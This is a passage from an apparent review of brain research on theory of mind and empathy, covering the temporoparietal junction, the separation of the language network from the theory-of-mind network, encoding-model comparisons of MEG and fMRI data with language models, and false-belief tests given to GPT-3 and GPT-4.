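The temporoparietal junction responded no more to the description of a tall woman than to the description of the planets, so the presence of a person was not enough to raise its response. Difficulty doesn't explain the stronger response to beliefs either, since people were slightly slower on the photograph questions than on the belief questions. In seven people who took part in both experiments, the part of the junction identified in the first experiment responded about twice as strongly to false beliefs as to false photographs.

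The photograph control is imperfect because a photograph of an apple on a branch accurately records the past, whereas Emily is mistaken about the present. A signpost that somebody has turned round would be a closer match, because it also gives false information about the present. The right temporoparietal junction also responds more to false beliefs than to closely matched stories about false signs and maps, which removes much of this concern. The wording of the stories raises a different problem, which researchers noticed only when they looked at the language regions.

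A follow-up study, *It's the thought that counts* (Saxe and Powell, 2006), compared stories about a person's thoughts with stories about bodily sensations and stories giving other social information about the person. The temporoparietal junction, particularly on the right, responds to thoughts but not to sensations such as hunger or pain. According to *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, an analysis of earlier imaging studies, the medial prefrontal cortex responded equally to all three kinds of story, which suggests that it handles socially relevant information about people in general.

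### Six ways of asking about a mind

If the network were specific to one kind of short story, it would be of limited interest. *Fractionating theory of mind* (2014) pooled imaging studies and sorted them by what participants had to do. Schurz and Perner (2015), in *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind*, describe the six groups with examples. The dorsal (upper) part of the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior (rear) part of the temporoparietal junction responded in all of them. Two neighbouring areas responded only in some:

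| Task | Example | Area above the junction, in the parietal lobe | Front of the junction and nearby temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Emily and the Porsche | yes | yes |
| Trait judgements | Could "nervous" be true of David? | yes | no |
| Strategic games | Play a game of cooperation against a person, then against a computer | no | no |
| Social animations | Watch two triangles move like a mother and child | no | yes |
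| Mind in the eyes | Pick the word that fits a photographed pair of eyes | no | yes |
| Rational actions | A prisoner breaks the window bars and goes to his bed; what next? | no | yes |

The temporal area seems to matter when people see or imagine somebody acting, or look at a face. On Perner's account, the parietal area matters when people think about someone who sees things differently from how they are or how most people see them, as with a false belief. Calling David nervous may also fit, since it can imply that he worries where others wouldn't. The results fit this account well, but Perner and Schurz worked out each theory's predictions after the meta-analysis was complete, and some predictions required a judgement about what a task involves.

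The right temporoparietal junction responded during the eyes test, which is hard to explain if the region represents only thoughts with a definite content, as Saxe and Kanwisher's work suggests. A pair of eyes may look worried without revealing what the person is worried about. Participants may have imagined the missing content, or the region may do something broader than represent beliefs.

### What else the region does

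Researchers had already linked the right temporoparietal junction to attention. In a standard experiment, a cue indicates where a target will probably appear. The region responds strongly when the target appears elsewhere, and more so when the cue is right 90% of the time than when it is right 60%. Damage in or near the region can cause spatial neglect, in which patients fail to notice things on one side of space, usually the left. In *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, Mitchell argued that the region is not reserved for attributing beliefs.

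Geng and Vossel (2013), in *Re-evaluating the role of TPJ in attentional control*, propose that the TPJ has one general function, contextual updating, which means revising a person's internal model of the situation when something new happens so that they can act appropriately. An unexpected target requires such a revision, and so might learning that John's Porsche is a Ford. But the reader also has to revise their model when the wind blows the apple down, so contextual updating alone doesn't explain why beliefs produce the larger response. Perhaps the reader of Emily's story keeps two models up to date, their own and Emily's.

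Defenders of a specialised region reply that the two functions occupy neighbouring but distinct areas, and some fMRI evidence supports this. Geng and Vossel consider the anatomical boundaries uncertain and expect specialised subregions even if the general account is right. If people understand minds partly through a general ability to track changing situations, a general-purpose learner such as a language model has less to learn than if people rely on a mechanism specific to understanding minds.

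The word "activation" can also mislead. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2026), in *Human brain network for reading the mind from the eyes*, scanned 60 people who judged either the emotion or the age of the person in 144 photographs of eyes. Some regions responded "more" to emotions only because their signal fell less far below its resting level. The medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, which both belong to the network, fell further below resting level during the emotion task than during the age task. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) left the precuneus out of their further analyses because its signal dropped during every kind of story. A region with a low signal may still be involved in a task, though. Zheltyakova and colleagues found that some areas with below-resting signals coordinated their activity with the rest of the network during the emotion task.

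Even a clear rise in activity during a task doesn't show that a region is necessary for it, because the region might only be receiving signals from another region that is. To show that a region is necessary, researchers have to study people in whom it is damaged or disrupt it briefly with magnetic pulses through the skull. Saxe (2018), in *Theory of mind neural basis*, reports that both methods point to the same regions as the imaging studies. That is important support, but brain damage often affects more than one ability. A stroke that affects belief reasoning may also disturb attention, and a patient who misses half of what is in front of them could fail a picture test for that reason alone.

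### Inferring a feeling and sharing it

An onlooker who sees Sydney crying at work may feel close to tears herself, or she may stay calm and work out that Sydney is relieved. Researchers who separate these responses usually reserve "empathy" for the shared feeling. *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking*, a review, adds that the onlooker must know the feeling came from Sydney. Otherwise it is emotional contagion, as when one crying baby sets off another. The review also notes that empathy has no single brain network, because the active regions depend on which feeling people share. For pain and other negative feelings, they include part of the cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, which responded to both disgusting smells and disgusted faces in Wicker's study.

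*Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) item analysis of empathy* (Tholen, Trautwein and colleagues, 2020) describes EmpaToM, a task that measures empathy and theory of mind in the same people. A participant watches a video of about 15 seconds in which someone describes an episode from their life, either distressing, such as an accident or a miscarriage, or neutral. The participant rates their own feelings and how much compassion they feel for the speaker, then answers a multiple-choice question, either about what the speaker thinks, wants or means, or about the facts of the episode. Both kinds of question follow both kinds of video, so the researchers can compare the videos to study empathy and the questions to study theory of mind.

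In an experiment with 178 people, each participant saw a fifth of a set of 240 videos and 240 questions from 60 speakers. Distressing videos produced more activity than neutral ones in the anterior insula, the cingulate and neighbouring frontal cortex, and an upper part of the temporoparietal junction. Questions about mental states produced more activity than factual questions in a lower part of the junction, the temporal poles and areas along the midline. The same pattern appeared in a second sample of 130 people.

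Tholen and colleagues also checked whether a few unusual videos could have produced the result. Most imaging studies treat their participants as a sample from a larger population but don't do the same for their stories, so one harrowing video could make a whole category look different. When the researchers treated the videos and questions as a sample too, they found the same two networks. Video length, word count and sentence complexity did not account for the activity.

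This design tests theory of mind more rigorously than empathy. Hearing somebody describe an assault is upsetting in itself, and a viewer could be frightened or angry while the speaker feels mostly shame. Comparing distressing with neutral videos shows that viewers reacted emotionally, but not that they felt the speaker's emotion. The task also provides little evidence about the intermediate case of inferring a feeling without sharing it, because its mental-state questions cover beliefs, wishes, irony, lies and social blunders.

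In *Toward a Hierarchical Model of Social Cognition*, Schurz, Radua and colleagues (2020) combined 188 studies with 4,207 participants. They sorted the studies into eleven types of task, six from research on theory of mind and five from research on empathy, such as watching someone in pain or reasoning about someone's emotions. They made an average brain map for each type and grouped the maps by similarity. This produced three groups: a mainly cognitive one, for tasks in which people must think about something other than what is in front of them; a mainly affective one, for tasks in which people witness emotion; and one for tasks that draw on both kinds of process. To see how far the grouping depended on individual studies, they repeated it 5,000 times, each time leaving out one study of every type. Most types stayed in the same group more than 90% of the time. They did not correct for publication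 bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings.

The brain evidence supports a distinction between sharing other people's feelings and inferring what they think or feel, but many ordinary situations call for both. The evidence also supports Jarvis and colleagues' view that cognitive and affective theory of mind are not one ability. Tests such as Social IQa require only inference.

### Understanding words and understanding minds

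Most of these tests consist of sentences, so people must understand language to pass them. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, review the evidence for a distinct language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas, usually in the left hemisphere. The network responds to both written and spoken language, and contributes to producing language as well as understanding it. Damage to it impairs language. Researchers locate the network in a particular person by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words.

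Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested whether the two networks stay separate outside carefully matched stories. They first located both networks in each of 43 people, using sentences and made-up words for the language network and false-belief and false-photograph stories for the theory-of-mind network. They did this individually because the exact position of these areas varies between people, and averaging brains together can blur neighbouring areas into one. The participants then heard or watched up to seven longer pieces. Three involved both language and mental states: a story, a scene from a radio-style play and an unscripted chat between two friends. Three involved mental states but no language: a silent Pixar cartoon, a film clip and an animation in which geometric shapes seem to plot and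 rescue one another. The seventh, a text about trees, involved language but hardly any mental states.

Participants had no task, so to test whether a brain region tracked a piece, the researchers measured how closely each person's signal in that region rose and fell with the average signal of everyone else. A region that responds to events in the plot should do so at the same moments in everyone. In the theory-of-mind network, the correlation was highest during the silent cartoon, at about 0.47, compared with 0.36 during the story and 0.09 during the text about trees. Overall, this network tracked silent and spoken pieces about minds equally well. In the language network, the correlation was 0.37 for the story and 0.20 for the tree text, and this network tracked spoken pieces about minds better than silent ones.

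The separation was incomplete. The language network followed the silent films to some degree, and the theory-of-mind network followed the text about trees a little. Paunov and colleagues suggest that signals may leak between networks that often work together, or that any text makes people think a little about what its author meant. Such weak correlations are hard to interpret. The same analysis found a correlation of about 0.18 during silent films in the early auditory cortex, which is not thought to follow plots. The study also used only one piece that wasn't about minds, the text about trees, which may differ from a play in many other ways, including how much people enjoy listening to it.

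A more direct challenge came from the false-photograph comparison itself. Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence of Theory of Mind Reasoning in the Human Language Network*, gave it to 151 people and found that every core language area responded more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Most of this difference seems to come from the stories' language rather than from reasoning about minds, because the two sets of stories match well in logic but less well in language. The effect shrank by 84% once Shain and colleagues accounted for linguistic differences such as surprisal, which is how unexpected each word is given the words before it, and the distance between words that depend on each other grammatically. The language network also showed no extra response to scenes about mental states in a silent film, where wording can't play a part.

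Paunov and colleagues cite studies in which some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, could still reason about mental states when the test used no words. They also cite people, including some autistic people, who have trouble with theory of mind but whose vocabulary and grammar are intact. If each ability can survive the loss of the other, neither can depend on the other completely. This is stronger evidence than imaging, though it comes from only some people with aphasia. Because they had spoken for decades before they fell ill, the studies show that an adult can reason about beliefs without working language, but do not show how much language helped them learn to do so as children.

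Not everyone accepts a clean division between the brain networks for language and for thinking about minds. Demirkan and Branzi (2025), in *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network*, combined 561 imaging studies and found that social content in language tasks engages two temporal areas in the right hemisphere, opposite the usual language areas. Shain and colleagues also found responses to social material there, though these were not specific to mental states. The theoretical article *Meaning as mentalization* goes further, drawing on recordings of the N400, an electrical brain response that normally reflects difficulty in fitting a word's meaning to its context. Some experiments produced an N400 when participants had to consider another person's mental state, even though the words posed no difficulty. The article concludes that thinking about minds affects how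 people process meaning, and that the two networks may coordinate very closely. Networks that coordinate closely can still be separate, and conversation requires such coordination.

### From separate networks to language models

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) applies the separation to language models. Its co-authors include Fedorenko and Kanwisher, whose work supplied much of the brain evidence. The paper distinguishes formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. Functional competence also takes reasoning, general knowledge and an understanding of other people. In the brain, the language network handles the formal part, and the rest depends on other networks, including the theory-of-mind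 network.

A model trained to predict the next word gets a great deal of practice in formal competence. Mahowald and colleagues judged that models of the early 2020s had come close to people in this respect, but that their functional competence remained patchy and often took special training or outside tools to improve. They proposed that a model that used language as people do might need separate mechanisms for the two, much as the brain has. On this view, a model could resemble a language network working without the brain's other networks, producing fluent sentences about Emily while lacking whatever keeps track of what she believes.

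The argument is a good reason not to treat fluency as a sign of understanding. People with aphasia can understand others without being fluent, and nothing in the brain evidence rules out fluency without such understanding. The argument also implies that gains in grammar need not bring gains in theory of mind, which researchers can test.

The separation between the brain's language and theory-of-mind networks doesn't imply that a model trained on text must lack theory of mind, and Mahowald and colleagues don't claim it does. That conclusion would require assuming that a language model corresponds to the language network alone. Both process words, but that doesn't limit what a model can learn from them. People wrote the training text using all of their brains, including the regions that track beliefs. Whoever wrote Emily's story had to work out that she would see a Porsche, and a model predicting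 the story's last word does better if it can work that out too. Training favours any internal process that makes the right word more likely, which might be a general way of tracking beliefs or a large collection of shortcuts that happen to work on familiar stories.

Paunov and colleagues' results suggest the same. Activity in their participants' theory-of-mind network closely tracked a spoken story, and the listeners had learned everything they knew about its characters through words. But the listeners also had a lifetime of experience with people, which a model lacks. It is still unknown whether text can substitute for that experience, and we can't find out by mapping the adult brain.

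A system doesn't need to divide the work of social understanding as the brain does. The human arrangement may owe something to evolution and to the order in which children learn, since infants who can't yet talk may already follow what others have and haven't seen. A model doesn't have that history, and could develop separate parts for language and for understanding minds, or use the same parts for both. Some studies of models' internals have found shared circuitry for beliefs, outdated photographs and computer code. If Geng and Vossel are right that the temporoparietal junction has a general function, people may also use more of the same machinery for minds and other matters than the name "theory-of-mind network" suggests.

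Mahowald and colleagues' argument is stronger when applied to sharing feelings. Predicting words does not require a system to feel distress at a story about a miscarriage, as EmpaToM's viewers did, and a model has no anterior insula and no body whose state an insula could register.

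## Brain recordings compared with language models

To test whether a language model represents a story's characters much as a reader's brain does, researchers can give a person and a model the same story and compare what happens inside each. They usually do this with an encoding model, a statistical model that predicts brain activity from the language model's internal representations of the text. Where the prediction fails, the brain may be responding to something the language model doesn't represent. Zhou and colleagues used this approach to argue that GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, lacked the social and emotional intelligence and the common sense about the physical world that readers have.

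### Predicting the signal word by word

Zhou and colleagues used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. MEG can follow the response to a single word, whereas fMRI measures blood oxygen, which takes seconds to change, so it blurs neighbouring words together. Eight people read Chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and four read Chapter 10, about 9,650 words altogether, with each word on the screen for half a second. MEG recordings are noisy, so the researchers predicted each reader's signal from the other readers' signals and averaged the results, which keeps mainly what the readers had in common. Another person listened to six stories from The Moth, a storytelling platform, hearing each at least twice.

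For every word, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL that word and the 19 words before it. The model processes text in 48 successive layers, and each layer represents the word as a long list of numbers. The encoding model takes the list from one layer and predicts the MEG signal at one sensor, in one 25-millisecond window:

predicted signal = W · x + b

Here x is the list of numbers, W holds a weight for each of them, and b is a constant. The method, called ridge regression, picks the weights that minimise

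Σ (actual signal − predicted signal)² + λ Σ W²

The second term penalises large weights to keep the regression from fitting noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers fitted the weights on nine tenths of the text and predicted the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had predicted every word using weights fitted on other words.

Layer 7 gave the best predictions, with a correlation of up to 0.53 between the predicted and actual signals. The timing was also plausible. From 75 to 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, predictions were best at the back of the head, where the cortex begins processing vision. They were then best over the temporal lobes, and after 250 milliseconds over the frontal lobe as well.

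According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the strongest models capture nearly all the explainable variance in brain responses to sentences. But *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) points out that a good fit doesn't show that a model and a brain reach the same information by the same steps. In that study, representations that took context into account did not predict activity across the whole brain much better than fixed representations of word meanings. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) argues that a good fit to the language network is also weak evidence of social understanding, because the brain has to pass sentences about beliefs on to the right temporoparietal junction.

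### What the badly predicted sentences had in common

To locate the failures, Zhou and colleagues computed an error for each word:

error(word) = (1/|S|) Σ (predicted signal − actual signal)²

The sum runs over S, the set of sensors whose signal the encoding model predicted better than chance. The researchers ranked sentences by average error and took the 100 worst and the 100 best. They showed GPT-3 samples from both groups and asked it to list ways the first group differed from the second. Another model, FLAN-T5-XXL, read pairs of sentences that GPT-3 had not seen and judged whether each proposed difference held. The validity score measures how much more often the proposed property applied to the badly predicted sentences than to the well predicted ones. If FLAN-T5-XXL judged 60% of the badly predicted sentences and 35% of the others to be emotionally intense, the validity would be 0.25.

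These were the five highest-scoring hypotheses for each text:

| Text | The badly predicted sentences were more likely to have | Validity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | a high level of emotional intensity | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| Harry Potter | complex grammar or sentence structure | 0.250 | 0.015 |
| Harry Potter | emotional language or descriptions | 0.238 | 0.008 |
| Harry Potter | tension or conflict | 0.237 | 0.023 |
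| Harry Potter | body language or other non-verbal cues | 0.225 | 0.032 |
| The Moth | fiction or exaggeration | 0.212 | 0.012 |
| The Moth | emotional or dramatic language | 0.150 | 0.090 |
| The Moth | references to cultural or social norms | 0.138 | 0.107 |
| The Moth | sensory details or imagery | 0.137 | 0.107 |
| The Moth | strong emotional or dramatic content | 0.100 | 0.173 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Eight of the ten best Harry Potter hypotheses meet that standard, but only one of the ten for The Moth does, and it isn't about emotion. Zhou and colleagues fairly describe the two lists as similar in theme, but the second only weakly confirms the first. Even for Harry Potter, "social and emotional intelligence" is an interpretation. The researchers' two themes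 leave out two of the ten hypotheses, which concern complicated grammar.

GPT-3 may also have drawn on what people had written about language models. Its instructions stated that models and humans diverged on the first group of sentences. One of its hypotheses included the explanation that emotionally charged sentences are hard for language models to interpret, which it could not have learned from the sentences themselves. FLAN-T5's check on unseen sentences guards against false proposals, but the properties considered still came from GPT-3.

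Ten people then checked the hypotheses. In each trial they saw a hypothesis and two Harry Potter sentences, one badly predicted and one well predicted, and said which sentence the hypothesis fitted better or that it fitted both equally. Half of the hypotheses came from the top ten and half from the bottom ten. People chose the badly predicted sentence in 53% of trials for the top ten and 49% for the bottom ten, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.093). The overall pattern of answers did differ between the two groups (p = 0.024), mostly because people answered "equally true" more often for the bottom ten. One person supplied 500 of the 1,400 trials. These results give the hypotheses only modest support. Even for hypotheses that had scored poorly, people chose the badly predicted sentence more often than the well predicted one, so the badly predicted sentences may simply have more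 happening in them.

### Training on social questions

If GPT-2 XL predicts brain recordings poorly because it lacks social knowledge, training it on questions about people should improve its predictions. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of the model on Social IQa, a set of three-choice questions about social situations, and another on PIQA, which asks practical questions such as what to do with boiled butter. After training, the first copy still answered only 55% of the Social IQa questions correctly.

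The copy trained on Social IQa predicted the Harry Potter recordings better than the original model at most sensors, from 50 to 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. To test whether the gain was specific to social content, three raters marked the words in Chapter 9 that described emotions or social interactions. The gain was larger for these words than for the rest, but only from 200 to 275 milliseconds. There was no such extra gain for words naming people and physical objects, so it seems tied to social content. The trained copies were no better than the original at predicting the next word in other chapters, so better language modelling does not explain the improvement.

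The result in the narrow window from 200 to 275 milliseconds is the paper's best evidence that social knowledge matters. The broader gain is less informative, because training on PIQA produced a similar one, and at 50 milliseconds a reader has barely begun to see the word. The social words were also hard to define, with a rater agreement of 0.54 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.87 for physical words. The raters' instructions excluded indirect signs of emotion, such as slamming a door, where a reader has to infer what somebody feels.

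In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) trained a small audio-video model to predict fMRI activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a region that responds to social interaction, as six people watched the sitcom *Friends*. The training made the model better at detecting sarcasm, even in clips from other sitcoms. Extra training on the same episodes without the brain data did not produce this gain. But the model was no better at recognising emotion in videos of people talking to a camera. Brain data can evidently improve a model's social understanding, though here it helped only with material much like the training episodes.

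### Emotional text and other people's minds

Zhou and colleagues' study, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, measured the emotional intensity of sentences but did not test whether readers had to infer what a character thinks or feels. One of its example sentences describes Neville Longbottom as "nervous and jumpy and frightened" before his first flight on a broomstick, which is emotionally intense but states his feelings outright. The Sally-Anne story has hardly any emotion, but readers have to work out a character's belief. Later papers may cite the study as evidence that models lack social understanding, but it supports a narrower claim.

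Emotional sentences could also produce larger errors even if the model misses nothing about emotion. Suppose a calm word produces a brain response of 1 unit and the encoding model predicts 0.8, giving a squared error of 0.04. If an exciting word produces a response of 2 units and the model predicts 1.6, it has captured the same proportion of the response, but the squared error is 0.16. Readers who become more alert during a tense scene may respond more strongly to every word in it because of their own excitement, not because of what they think a character feels.

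GPT-2 XL also had less context than the readers. The sentence about Neville has 24 words, so by the time the model reached the last one, its 19-word window no longer included his name. The readers had followed the whole chapter, and some may have known the book. The choice of layer matters too, because layer 7 comes early and information about a character's feelings might emerge only in later layers. The researchers repeated the search with the last layer, and the best hypotheses were about strange creatures and dialogue. One hypothesis mentioned characters' emotions, but its validity was only 0.11 (p = 0.20). No hypothesis for that layer reached significance.

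The method can find only information that the MEG signal contains and the model's layer lacks, or at least doesn't hold in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It therefore misses anything the model represents and the brain doesn't, as well as any social inference that MEG fails to pick up. Averaging the readers together also removes individual differences in their reactions, which is where one would expect to see the effects of introspection. Zhou and colleagues note that they used only narrative stories, so they may have missed other differences.

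### Larger models

Zhou and colleagues did not find the social gap when they repeated the search in the same paper with Llama-2 7B, a 2023 Meta model with almost five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. The top hypothesis was that badly predicted sentences involved action or movement, such as running or tiptoeing (validity 0.300, p = 0.005). None of the ten hypotheses mentioned characters' emotions or relationships, and the closest, about frightening situations and suspense, was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 may have a better grasp of social and emotional contexts. The list of hypotheses may also be unstable, changing with the model, the layer and the sample of sentences. Either way, the original result is poor evidence about language models in general.

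Other studies also find that better models fit the brain better. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), which used MEG, reports that larger models and longer contexts bring models closer to the brain's processing. Zhou and colleagues' main analysis used neither larger models nor longer contexts. Lei, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?*, compared 14 models with fMRI recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*. Models that did better at picking the correct translation of a sentence from the book also predicted brain activity better. But the study looked only at language regions and did not separate social from other content.

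Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found a difference between people and language models that persists in larger models. They used MEG to record a Mandarin speaker's brain activity as the speaker retold eight stories, then played the audio to 22 listeners in the scanner. When people understand a story, their brain activity partly follows the speaker's. To find out which aspects of word meaning account for this, the researchers had 20 other people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, time, causality, emotion and "socialness".

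Both the human ratings and the models' ratings helped explain how closely the listeners' brains followed the speaker's, beyond what the sound of the speech explained. Larger models' ratings were closer to the human ratings, and so were the brain patterns they predicted. The largest remaining differences were in animacy, emotion and socialness. This is better evidence for a social gap than Zhou and colleagues' list of hypotheses, because the researchers chose the ten dimensions in advance and tested newer models. But the gap is in the meanings of single words, which people and models rated out of context. A model could disagree with people about how emotional the word "promise" is and still correctly predict that someone who breaks a promise will disappoint a friend.

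### Features about people

An encoding model normally predicts brain activity from hundreds or thousands of a language model's internal numbers. These numbers mean nothing individually, so the results can show that the language model predicts activity in a brain region without showing why. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) addresses this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the language model's numbers as a small set of active features, chosen from some 32,000. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable. One becomes active for text about scenery, for example, and another for informal talk about emotions and relationships.

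Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. Lepori and colleagues used features from Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, to predict how each voxel, a tiny block of brain tissue, responded. Earlier work had explained many voxels by how difficult a sentence is to process or how concrete its meaning is. Among the voxels that neither property explained, the researchers found a group of 32 that responded to sentences about people. The features that predicted these voxels' responses included ones for emotions and relationships, people taking part in events, and pronouns such as "his" and "their".

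They then searched for the same pattern in another 1,490 voxels, without using any information about location. In five of the eight participants, the matching voxels were mostly at the left temporoparietal junction. Of the 178 matching voxels, 80% were inside the area that earlier theory-of-mind studies had mapped there, compared with 23% of the voxels that the features predicted well but that showed a different pattern. Most of the matching voxels were outside the language network.

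Even a small model trained on text has features that predict activity in a region linked to social understanding, which is evidence against the idea that such models represent nothing about people. The result doesn't show that the model tracks beliefs. The features concern people in general, and the participants did no theory-of-mind task, so Lepori and colleagues don't claim that the voxels belong to the theory-of-mind network. To find out, researchers would need a comparison like Saxe and Kanwisher's between Emily's height and her mistaken belief. The study also covered only the left hemisphere, whereas the evidence for a response specific to thoughts is stronger on the right.

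### Watching and listening to people

Much social information is never written down, and comparisons using film and speech find a larger gap between models and people. Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, tested more than 350 image, video and language models on three-second clips of people doing things, often together. The language models received captions that people had written for each clip. They were the best at predicting viewers' ratings of social qualities, such as whether the people were acting jointly, but did poorly at predicting fMRI responses in the visual pathway thought to specialise in social scenes. Video models predicted those responses better, and no model matched both the ratings and the brain responses. The captions helped the language models a good deal, since a person had already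 watched each clip and described the action. Shuffling the words of a caption made little difference to most predictions, so most did not depend on knowing who did what to whom.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies*, had three models that accept images as well as text (Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaDA-V) rate frames from three short cartoons. The models rated how strongly a viewer would perceive the characters' mental states and how positive or negative the moment was (its valence). People had rated the same films continuously with a joystick. The average correlation between the models' and people's ratings was 0.434 for valence and 0.265 for mental states, and the models agreed more with each other than with people.

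The gap on mental states may come partly from what the models were given. They saw still frames without sound, and agreement on mental states was weakest for a clip from *Despicable Me*, which has a lot of dialogue. When the researchers added descriptions of earlier scenes, two of the three models' ratings often moved closer to people's. The rating scale is also a crude measure of theory of mind, since viewers rate how much mental life they perceive and are not asked what a character believes.

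Huang and colleagues also used the ratings to predict the brain activity of other people, mostly children and teenagers, who had watched the cartoons in a scanner. For one film, the models' ratings predicted activity in more regions than the human ratings did. A follow-up, *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that simple visual features such as edges predicted brain activity better than scene descriptions or social ratings. Brain activity that tracked both human and model ratings of mental states appeared most consistently in the visual cortex. A scene in which characters show their feelings probably also has more faces and movement, so these ratings may predict brain activity without measuring anything about minds. The follow-up also cites more favourable work in which GPT-4V's ratings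 of social features closely matched people's, as did the brain activity associated with those ratings.

People also use a speaker's voice to judge what is likely to be true of them. *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (Wu, Duan and Cai, 2025) compares two models that accept speech with recordings of electrical brain activity from 60 people, who heard sentences that did or didn't suit the speaker. When a man said he was going for a manicure, which breaks a stereotype, listeners showed an N400, a response linked to fitting a word into its context. When a man said he was pregnant, they showed a later response called the P600, which researchers associate with correcting an apparent error. Qwen2-Audio's surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is to the model, was higher for unsuitable words and predicted the size of the N400. The other model,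 Ultravox, was barely sensitive to the speaker. Neither model's surprisal separated stereotypes from biological impossibilities as listeners' brains did. But surprisal is a single number for each word, so a model could distinguish the two cases internally without its surprisal showing the difference.

These film and speech studies found that a social gap persisted on some measures in some models that came after GPT-2 XL, mainly on measures involving emotion and moving scenes. The studies mostly used small models, so they can't show whether the gap remains in the strongest current ones. None of them tested whether a model could work out what somebody mistakenly believes.

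## Standard story tests given to people and models

Standard story tests directly measure whether a model can work out what somebody mistakenly believes, and models' scores have risen quickly. In 2022 the largest GPT-3 model barely beat guessing on questions about characters' beliefs. A year later GPT-4 matched adults on most of the standard tests, and by the end of 2025 the leading models did so well on many of the older tests that the scores no longer distinguished them.

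### GPT-3 in 2022

Zhou and colleagues base their statement that models fall short of people on a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, who tested three sizes of GPT-3 on 1,954 questions from Social IQa. The largest, Davinci, got 55% right, more than 30 points below people, while guessing would get about a third right. It did 5 to 15 points worse on questions about anyone other than the main character. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by looking after Tracy's children for the summer, and the question asks what Tracy will want to do next. The right answer is to let Aubrey know that they are appreciated. Davinci chose saving up for a holiday, which would make sense for Aubrey.

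On ToMi, the collection of Sally-Anne stories written by a program, Davinci got at most 60% of the questions about characters' beliefs right, while guessing between the two possible answers would get 50%. It got 90 to 100% of the factual questions right, so it had not simply lost track of the objects. After seeing four solved examples, it tended to name the object's latest location, which is correct only when the character saw the move.

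Sap and colleagues concluded that making models larger was probably not the best way to give them social intelligence. Their results for three sizes of GPT-3 supported this, since the larger versions scored only slightly higher. But they also cite a score of 73% on Social IQa for PaLM, a larger Google model, which was well above GPT-3's.

### Forty new false-belief tasks

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested eleven models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, on 40 newly written tasks. Half were Sally-Anne stories, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. The others were like the test with the sweet box full of pencils. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. The model then completes one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and another about what she tells a friend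 she has found before opening it. The right answers are "popcorn" and "chocolate".

Each task also included three true-belief controls. In these, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains and she believes him. In each case, she should tell her friend "popcorn". Kosinski repeated all four stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped, which made eight stories and 16 sentences to complete. A model had to get all 16 right to solve the task. As with the paired Sally-Anne stories, simple rules such as always repeating the label fail at least one version. Someone choosing at random between the two words would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

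GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those about containers but only 60% of the Sally-Anne stories. GPT-3.5 and the best version of GPT-3 solved 20%, and the smaller and older models solved none. In an earlier version of the study, which had no controls, the same GPT-3 model had solved 90%. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories and to 20% when he added the controls, while GPT-4's fell only from 95% to 75%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still lists a score of 93% for GPT-3 and a comparison with nine-year-olds, which the final version of Kosinski's study does not support.

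Kosinski compared GPT-4 with average scores from 178 studies of children and placed it level with six-year-olds. The comparison is rough and probably understates GPT-4's performance, because studies of children rarely require 16 correct answers for a task to count as solved.

He also gave GPT-4 Sam's story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which describes only a bag full of popcorn, the model predicted that Sam would tell her friend "popcorn". "Chocolate" became more likely after the story mentioned the false label, and almost certain once it was clear that Sam had not looked inside. A model that always named the first container or the label would not produce this pattern.

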